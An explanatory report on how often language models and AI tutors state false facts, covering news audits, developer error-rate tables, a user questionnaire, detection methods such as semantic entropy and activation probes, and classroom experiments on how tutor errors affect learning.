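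Journalists found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of poor sourcing. Two months later, Google's models led the FACTS table. These results are compatible because the journalists assessed a consumer product as a reader would see it, including its links and attributions, while FACTS tests the underlying model. The journalists also used versions from the first half of 2025, which are all now out of date.

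A 20% rate of accuracy problems is still high for products with access to the web. News is difficult for a language model because the facts change after training and the search has to find the latest report. Questions about settled scientific facts would probably produce fewer errors. The audit's 20% figure is evidence about news answers and should not be applied to chatbots in general.

### Developers' figures from ordinary use

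Developers can see what people ask, so they can best measure everyday error rates. OpenAI has done this with prompts that represent ChatGPT conversations. A model grader with web access checks the answers for factual errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one major error.

OpenAI published the first group of results below when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The second group comes from the GPT-5.2 system card of December 2025, as AIgazine reported it.

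| Publication and model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| August 2025: o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| August 2025: GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| August 2025: GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025: GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| December 2025: GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| December 2025: GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

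GPT-5 Thinking appears in both groups. Its share of wrong claims fell by three quarters, while its share of answers with a major error rose by half. A better model would normally improve on both, so the cause is more likely a change in the measurement than in the model.

The August chart also gives an average of 7.2 correct claims per answer for this model. At an error rate of 4.5%, 100 answers would contain about 34 wrong claims, but fewer than five of those answers had a major error, so most of the mistakes must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers. If answers were still the same length in December, 100 of them would contain only about eight wrong claims, yet about seven answers would have a major error, so nearly every mistake would have to be major and in a different answer. More likely, the later grader split answers into more claims, or the later prompts produced longer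 answers.

Within the December group, the error rate fell from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking by 27% for claims and 21% for answers with a major error. Comparing GPT-5 Thinking's 4.5% with GPT-5.2 Thinking's 0.8% would instead suggest a fall of more than 80%. AIgazine described a reduction of 30% to 40%, which is closer to the comparison with GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI said only that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

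OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that readers should generally not compare its new safety benchmark scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The same caution applies to scores for factual errors. OpenAI calls the safety benchmarks "Production Benchmarks", but they use deliberately difficult conversations and measure whether the model produces disallowed content, so they do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong.

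OpenAI's figures come closest to ordinary use of any here, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check, because the conversations are private and the company that sells the model also chooses the prompts and the grader. The results still help show how common major errors are. By OpenAI's count, about one answer in 17 from GPT-5.2 Thinking had a major factual error. That is far below the rates on HalluHard, but someone who asks ten questions a day like those in OpenAI's sample would get a major error about every two days.

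### What user ratings measure

Companies also ask users how reliable an answer seemed. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, offer a standard questionnaire for this purpose. It has ten statements, two for each of five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation, and response to correction. One statement in each pair is favorable and the other unfavorable. Users rate both from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the score for the topic is

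s = (favorable rating − unfavorable rating) / 4

Suppose a user disagrees (−1) that false information was easy to recognise and agrees (+1) that the model presented it confidently and misleadingly. The score for deceptive presentation is then (−1 − 1)/4, or −0.5. The overall score is the average of the five topic scores and ranges from −1 to +1.

In the validation study, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots, giving 386 ratings. They asked questions they knew the answers to and trick questions about things that did not exist. The average score was 0.24 overall, 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for deceptive presentation. In 44% of the ratings, users agreed that the chatbot had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, while in 23% they agreed that it had often produced false information. Users seem to have been bothered more by how hard the errors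 were to spot than by how many there were.

Müller and colleagues state that the scale measures perceived reliability. They did not check whether the answers were true and have not compared the scores with any objective measure of error. Users cannot report falsehoods they do not notice, so a chatbot that is convincingly wrong could get an excellent rating. Deceptive presentation is also hard to rate, because a user who saw no false information has no good way to say whether it was easy to recognise. This may be one reason users' paired ratings were least consistent on that topic.

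The researchers propose a direct test with at least 200 conversations. Users would fill in the questionnaire, and experts would check the AI's answers in the same conversations claim by claim. The researchers expect a correlation of at least 0.4 between the two scores. A correlation below 0.2, they write, would mean that the scale does not measure what its name implies and that they would need to rename or restructure it.

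## Detecting confabulation in a single answer

Benchmarks measure average error rates, but someone reading an answer needs to know whether that answer is wrong. To estimate this, a detector gives each answer a suspicion score. If the score passes a set threshold, the software can warn the user, search for evidence or withhold the answer.

Some detectors have the model answer the same question several times and compare the results. Others ask the model how sure it is, or read the numbers inside the network as it writes. These methods don't look anything up, so they can work where no reliable source is available.

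Researchers usually judge a detector by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores answers at random has 0.5. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if nearly all the answers are right.

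### Comparing several answers

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which OATML tested in its 2024 paper. It has three steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. OATML used ten answers.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" form one group. A second language model makes this judgment.
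3. It computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's share of the answers and the sum covers all the groups.

Suppose a model names Australia's capital ten times, and the answers fall into groups of seven, two and one.

| Group | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

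The semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. It would also be 0.80 if seven answers were "Sydney" and two were "Canberra", because the score does not depend on which group is right. A high score suggests that the model is uncertain about the question, but it does not show which answer to believe.

This example uses the simpler of two versions. The other weights each answer by the probability the model gave to the words in it, but some companies do not reveal these probabilities. OATML found that the two versions performed about equally well.

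The grouping step can go wrong. OATML asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only the year. The software put these in separate groups because a year does not imply an exact date, so it wrongly flagged a correct answer.

In these 2024 tests, on models such as LLaMA 2, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which counts each wording as a different answer, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a simple probe of the model's internal activations scored 0.687.

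Long answers take more work to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, OATML split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and generated three new answers to every question. This method did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but checking a page of text requires many extra model runs.

### Errors that repeat

If the model answers "Sydney" all ten times, there is only one group, with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten answers of "Canberra". Majority voting, which some mathematics tutors use to choose among several solutions, also fails to detect an error that the model repeats every time.

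Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined self-consistent errors in four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They generated 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every extra answer had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and the question set. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about chance level or worse.

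That collapse follows almost directly from the definition, since an error that never varies has no entropy. Tan and colleagues compared how often such errors occur in nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of their errors.

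### Asking the model how sure it is

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 private multiple-choice questions and 15 models or settings, including three effort levels of GPT-5. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence would average 0.1875.

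Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score among the models, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is weak, because the most accurate model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five poor results are better evidence, since those models would have scored better by guessing at random and saying they were guessing.

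Newer models differ widely too. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents and ran each question three times. When the folder held only the documents needed to answer the questions, GPT-5.6-sol put its confidence at 90% or more on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Its percentages varied too little to help a user pick out the wrong answers.

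Claude Fable 5's percentages were more informative. In the same test, it was right on 95% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, and on 65% of those it gave with 80–89% confidence. The second group had only 20 answers, so the 65% figure is rough.

When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the six models stated at least 80% confidence on 72% of their wrong answers. That share fell to about 50% after a review found that the original grader had rejected some right answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". On either figure, accepting every answer with a stated confidence of at least 80% would let through about half of the errors or more.

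Small models are worse at stating how confident they are. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities they assign to their own words separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does. The models therefore have some information about their likely errors that their stated confidence does not convey.

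### Reading the model's internal activations

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses one of these lists to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a figure between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on answers already labelled right or wrong.

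In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score long answers word by word. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in the models' answers and mark each as supported or not. They trained the probes on about 25,000 answers. The trained probes work while the model writes and need no extra answers or searches.

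On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly had 0.90. A form of semantic entropy adapted to long text had 0.71.

The better probe caught about 70% of invented items at a setting where it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 names, dates and citations, of which 50 are invented. It would catch 35 of the 50 and also flag 95 genuine items, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. In a separate test on SimpleQA, the system stopped and said "I don't know" whenever the probe's score was too high. Reducing errors substantially this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and Obeso and colleagues judge the method not yet ready for practical use.

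The labels used to judge the probe were also imperfect, so some of its apparent mistakes may be labelling mistakes. When tested on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Other methods use activations without any training. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) measures how strongly a model's activations for the question are related to those for its answer, and treats a weak relationship as a warning. On open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method's AUROC was about 29% higher in relative terms than that of the best other single-answer method. Its AUROC was also about 3% higher than that of the best method that compares several answers, and the method took roughly half the computing time.

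Probes also detect repeated errors better than semantic entropy does. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, a probe trained and tested on the same question set had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on these self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied. Adding a second probe, which read a different model's activations as it processed the same answer, raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

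A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer. But errors by models from different companies are not fully independent. Sánchez found that the six models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 after the grading review.

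### A re-test of 14 methods

Kim and colleagues compared these kinds of signal directly by re-testing 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two small models from their study of reworded questions. They asked the methods' developers to run the experiments to make sure the methods were used properly.

Kim and colleagues gave each method only the original question. They scored each method separately on persistent errors (those no rewording fixed), fixable errors and expressed uncertainty. They call the persistent errors confabulations and the fixable ones semantic illusions. The scoring used two sets of labels, one made without the instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" and one made with it. The table gives averages for the seven methods that estimate uncertainty.

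| | Persistent errors | Fixable errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels without the invitation** | | | |
| Average suspicion score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Corrected, where the method attempts it | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| **Labels with the invitation** | | | |
| Average suspicion score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
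| Corrected, where the method attempts it | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, and missed these least often. Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure, because the reader can already see that such answers are uncertain. With the second set of labels, the detectors also missed half of the persistent errors. With the first set, they missed slightly fewer persistent errors than fixable ones. Across all the detection methods, however, including those that do not estimate uncertainty, persistent errors were about 6% less likely to be detected.

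The two halves of the table use the same detectors and answers but different labels. Under the second half's labels, the uncertainty column includes many confident errors that a reader would want flagged, so that half makes the detectors look worse than they were. The first half avoids this problem but has very few questions in its uncertainty column.

Miss rates also varied greatly between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. The table is a poor guide to which detector to buy because these measures cover only wrong answers, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

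The results on correction are clearer. Methods that estimate uncertainty corrected about 30% of the fixable errors they flagged, but no more than 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that bring in outside knowledge did best on persistent errors, but corrected only about 20% of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacked the missing fact.

Results also depended on the kind of signal a method used. Methods that use the model's stated uncertainty were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting persistent errors, which contain no words of doubt. Methods that compare answers corrected the most fixable errors. Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, those that read internal activations were best at detecting persistent errors, and caught them more often than fixable ones. Each group had only two to four methods, and two methods belonged to more than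 one group. The advantage of internal signals is still fairly credible because Tan and colleagues also found it using different models and a different definition of a persistent error.

### Whether detectors work on new material

A probe may learn to detect some feature of its training examples other than whether they are true. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found this problem with RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers based on documents. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on one of the set's three tasks, turning structured data into prose, compared with about half on the other two.

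A classifier that flagged every answer from the data task and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, while a leading detector, ReDeEP, had between 0.73 and 0.75. Within the data task, a version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Detectors developed on RAGTruth had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 when tested on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions.

Other researchers have had better results. Obeso and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of about 0.9 on medical questions and 0.88 on mathematics problems, although neither was in the training data. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a probe that uses several layers and also does well on subjects outside its training data.

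The breadth of the training data may explain much of the difference. Obeso and colleagues trained on thousands of long answers about many subjects, with labels for individual names and dates. Dubanowska and colleagues used a narrower set with an easy shortcut. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its detector, trained on mathematics answers from GPT-4o mini, performed worse on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. After testing it on programming tasks, the researchers concluded that it needed more varied training data.

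A detector's accuracy also depends on the length of the answers it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the loss was less than 0.05. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but a detector trained only on them is a poor choice for reports or medical advice.

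Another obstacle is that outsiders cannot see the activations of the leading commercial models. Software that compares only the text of a question and its answer does not overcome this obstacle. Marín argues that such software cannot tell which of two similar answers, such as "Sydney" and "Canberra", is true.

A more promising approach is to have an open-weight model read the commercial model's answer and to probe the open-weight model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open-weight models, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's answers. All the probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because a small model cannot recognise facts it never learned. This could be a problem when using a small open-weight model to check a much larger commercial one.

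*Grounding Probes* (2026) takes the same approach to answers based on documents, using English RAGTruth data. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when averaged over tasks scored separately. Scoring tasks separately removes the shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found. But on answers from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time, the probe's F1 score for finding errors fell from 0.76 to 0.40. OpenAI reports that major factual errors are even rarer in GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers.

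## AI tutors: experiments on errors and learning

Detectors still miss many wrong answers, so readers have to catch some errors themselves. Students have trouble doing this because they are still learning the subject. Researchers have counted the mistakes that AI tutors make in class, and some have given learners wrong explanations to measure the effect on learning.

### How often tutors are wrong

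In 2024 Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari of the University of California, Berkeley, published an early method for making AI mathematics help more accurate. According to KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, they had ChatGPT solve each problem ten times and kept the most common answer, a technique called majority voting.

| Subject | Errors in single answers | Errors in the most common of ten |
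|---|---|---|
| Basic high-school algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Voting selects the answer ChatGPT gives most often. If four of ten attempts at an equation are correct and the other six all give different wrong answers, voting selects the correct one, but it fails if those six give the same wrong answer. ChatGPT probably repeated its mistakes more often in statistics than in algebra, which would explain why voting helped less in statistics.

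A much later model also repeats some mistakes. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 multiple-choice questions on basic mechanics. The model answered each question 100 times with a single letter and was right 76% of the time. It got 14 questions right in at least 98 of the 100 attempts, and three questions wrong every time. Majority voting would therefore have scored between 70% and 85%, depending on the other three questions, so it might have lowered the score. On 26 questions about electricity and magnetism, GPT-5.1 was right 57% of the time. A tutor that receives typed questions and can write out its working may well do better.

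Error rates in real classes vary widely. In 2023, the developers of SmartTest, a law tutor built on GPT-4, tested it in a criminal law course over five rounds, with an average of 35 students each. According to the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, between 40% and 54% of conversations about short legal scenarios contained inaccurate, misleading or incorrect feedback. For simpler questions, such as the maximum sentencing discount for a guilty plea, the figure was between 6% and 27%. Sometimes SmartTest told a student that a wrong answer was right and then gave the correct answer.

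The developers later used newer models, including GPT-4.5, to replay some of the exchanges in which GPT-4 had given poor feedback. The newer models were not consistently better, and some of their replies were worse. Because the replay used only these exchanges, it does not provide an overall error rate for the newer models, which are now also out of date.

Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, made far fewer errors in a 2025 trial at five UK secondary schools. It drafted messages to pupils aged 13 to 15 on Eedi, a mathematics platform, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.14%. According to Eedi, most of these were misread images. For example, LearnLM might write that a pupil had chosen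 answer A when the pupil had chosen B.

The reviewers looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that the teachers had changed, so the count leaves out any error that a teacher overlooked and approved. If the teachers noticed only half of the errors, the true rate would still be only 0.28%. Most of the teachers' changes had nothing to do with accuracy. About 44% adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and about 20% adjusted the tone.

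LearnLM's task was also easier than SmartTest's. Eedi's software gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, so it rarely had to work out the mathematics. The two error rates use different units. At an error rate of 0.14% per message, about 1.4% of ten-message conversations would contain an error. That is still a small fraction of SmartTest's rate, and the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap.

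No More Marking, an assessment company, called LearnLM's error rate impressive but noted that the trial did not report how often human tutors made mistakes. It added that textbooks and older tutoring programs can come close to zero errors. A school choosing between an AI tutor and prewritten hints would need to consider this difference in error rates.

### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

In the LearnLM trial, a teacher could correct a bad draft before it reached a pupil. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied what happens when nobody corrects the chatbot's errors. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying.

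The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot when they wanted. They could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. Each response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small cash bonus for reports.

Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. The lower accuracy suggests that most participants did not notice the errors, though some may have noticed one without reporting it. Undetected errors also reduced participants' belief in their own ability.

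Some participants checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a poor strategy for beginners, who may know too little to notice a conflict or may start with a wrong idea that the chatbot confirms. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, partly because its writing was fluent and confident. People who trusted it less were more likely to report errors correctly.

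Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. The errors reduced practice accuracy more for women and for people who knew less about statistics. Li suggests that teachers might introduce such a chatbot late in a course, when students have learned the basics and are preparing for a test.

The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that the researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results. Those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. However, the chatbot's errors concerned the same topics as the practice problems, so the gap measures the harm from an error that a learner encounters. The harm from an average tutoring session depends on how often the tutor makes errors. If a tutor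 misled a pupil on one topic in 50, and accuracy on that topic fell by 35 percentage points, the pupil's average across all topics would fall by 0.7 points.

### Learning from feedback that is always wrong

Another experiment from 2025 seems to contradict this one. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and had each group work on twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, which was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another, and always wrong for the third. The fourth group received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong and those whose feedback was always right both improved significantly more than those who received none. Steinbach and colleagues report no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time.

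| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 177 | 252 |
| Subject | Introductory statistics | Mathematics problems |
| Errors | Planted factual errors about the topic | Errors in 0%, 50% or 100% of feedback |
| Comparison | The same kind of chatbot without errors | No feedback |
| Assignment | Quasi-experimental | Random |
| Outcome | Accuracy on practice problems | Gain from a pre-test to an identical post-test |

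The studies used different comparison groups, which explains part of the conflict between their results. Li and colleagues compared a flawed chatbot with an accurate one, while the surprising result from Steinbach and colleagues comes from comparing flawed feedback with no feedback. Both results can hold if a flawed tutor is worse than an accurate one but better than none.

The type of error also matters. Suppose a tutor solves 3x + 5 = 20 by subtracting 5 and dividing by 3, but gives the answer as 6 instead of 5. A pupil can still learn the method. But if a statistics chatbot confuses the mean with the median, the learner gets a rule that will fail on later problems. An early experiment by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, *Math Education with Large Language Models*, supports this distinction. Learners who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than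 those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer.

Learners may also have found it easier to distrust feedback that was always wrong. In Steinbach and colleagues' study, the group that received such feedback spent more time on the tasks and was more confused than the group without feedback. Learners who received more errors also rated the feedback as less accurate. The researchers think noticing the errors made people study the feedback more closely. Feedback that is wrong half the time is harder to judge, which might explain why the group that received it showed no significant gain. But each group had only about 63 people, so the study could have missed a real gain.

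Both studies measured short-term outcomes. Steinbach and colleagues asked the same questions before and after the feedback, so learners could improve by remembering a question and trying a different answer. The group without feedback had the same opportunity, so repetition alone does not explain the difference between groups. But the test does not show whether learners could solve a new problem. Li and colleagues measured accuracy during practice, when a learner might apply a wrong explanation moments after reading it. Some of the harm might fade once a teacher or textbook corrected the mistake.

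The results from Li and colleagues are the better guide for a tutor in ordinary use. A good tutor is right most of the time, so pupils have reason to trust it, and its occasional errors look just like its correct explanations. The benefit Steinbach and colleagues found seems to depend on learners noticing that something is wrong.

### What warnings do

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a notice with seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a Tokyo secondary school in autumn 2025. They recruited 270 pupils and analysed data from 252, as the other 18 were absent. The pupils practised solving pairs of linear equations with a program in which a cartoon fox gave hints.

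In each of seven classes, the researchers randomly chose twelve pupils to see a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The other pupils saw a message that only asked them to read carefully. The warned pupils requested 1.09 hints per step, 45% more than the other pupils' 0.75. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many mistakes they made or how long they took.

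Maddox never made a mistake, because the researchers had written every hint in advance. The experiment therefore shows that a warning changes what pupils do, but not that it helps them catch errors. The researchers report no test scores, because class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test. It is also unclear why warned pupils asked for more hints. They may have wanted to check one hint against another, or the warning may have made them less sure of their own work. Some may have clicked through the hints just to reach the answer.

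A tutor can also express uncertainty within its answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that always did this. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong responses, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant uncertainty doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong, so those who become wary of the chatbot may also ignore correct help. The researchers recommend making expressions of uncertainty more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

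To express doubt more credibly, many current models would need better calibration. The same study found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic, perhaps because there was less text to work through, but did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

People catch many more errors when asked to judge each answer. Deutsch and Oca showed four GPT-5.1 solutions, two of them wrong, to 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). They caught 92% of the errors, compared with about 15% in the statistics experiment. These students also knew more about the subject and had no other task to distract them from checking.

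If an accurate tutor got 20 out of 1,000 solutions wrong and students judged them at the same rates, they would catch about 18 of the errors but also reject more than 200 correct solutions. Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect false solutions, but in their data students more often rejected a correct solution than accepted a false one. Students who used AI more frequently were less accurate in judging the solutions, but the correlation was moderate (−0.36), and a sample of 38 people judging four solutions each is too small to support strong conclusions.

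Telling students how often their classmates miss AI errors might also make them more careful, but the evidence is very weak. Dang and Nguyen surveyed 43 students at King's College London for *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*. They write that the informed students were less confident about detecting errors, but their table shows these students were more confident.

### Trials of whole tutoring systems

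Trials of complete tutoring systems measure the overall effect on learning, including any harm from errors that reach pupils. In an early example from 2024, Pardos and Bhandari gave 274 adults recruited online a short set of mathematics problems. KQED reports that those who could see ChatGPT's solutions as hints improved by 17%, while those who could see human tutors' hints improved by less than 12%. The researchers had removed ChatGPT's wrong solutions beforehand, so the trial tested only accurate AI help.

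The LearnLM trial also had a safeguard, since teachers reviewed every message. After a session with LearnLM, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. The advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), so there may have been no real difference. The advantage over prewritten hints was much clearer.

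A larger trial in 2026 tested whether such gains last. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that Eedi and Google DeepMind assigned each of 1,179 pupils at ten UK schools to one kind of help for the whole study. Pupils who chatted with an AI or human tutor answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% for those given the platform's standard help. After ten weeks, however, neither kind of tutoring had raised scores on Star Maths, a standardised test. Eedi's Bibi Groot said that tutored pupils had probably covered less material in more depth. Tutored girls tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls without a tutor, while tutoring may have set boys back.

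Only 916 pupils took Star Maths both before and after the trial. Eedi's *Launched*, an announcement from the start of the trial, gives the number of pupils as 1,525, so 40% of them are missing from the comparison. If the missing pupils differed between groups, the flat result could be misleading.

Other trials have found clear benefits. At Harvard, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) concluded that students learned more with an AI physics tutor than in a class based on active learning. In Sierra Leone, Google tested Gemini's Guided Learning mode with 1,763 junior secondary students over eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a gain in mathematics of 0.258 standard deviations over the control group, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

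Teachers in Sierra Leone planned the lessons and led class discussions, so the gain reflects the whole programme and not the software alone. Only 2% of Guided Learning's messages gave direct solutions, and 76% contained questions to help students work out the answer. Students who began with stronger mathematics skills gained most, possibly because weaker students were less able to spot bad advice, but the announcement gives no error rate that would help test this.

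AI help can also reduce learning for reasons other than confabulation. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares several randomised trials, including one with 839 Turkish high school students. Students who practised with plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the control group but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without AI. Those whose GPT-4 had instructions to act as a tutor scored about the same as the control group. The students with plain GPT-4 probably learned less because they let it do work they needed to do themselves.

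The largest loss came from a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, though the evidence for this was weaker. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the researchers suggest that the tutor drew students away from existing learning activities. Only 30 instructors took part, so differences between their classes could have affected the results even with this many students.

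*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts these college results with those of another study, in which a little AI-supported mathematics practice seemed to help struggling middle schoolers. The students' ages, subjects and use of the tools all differed, so the contrast does not show which factor mattered.

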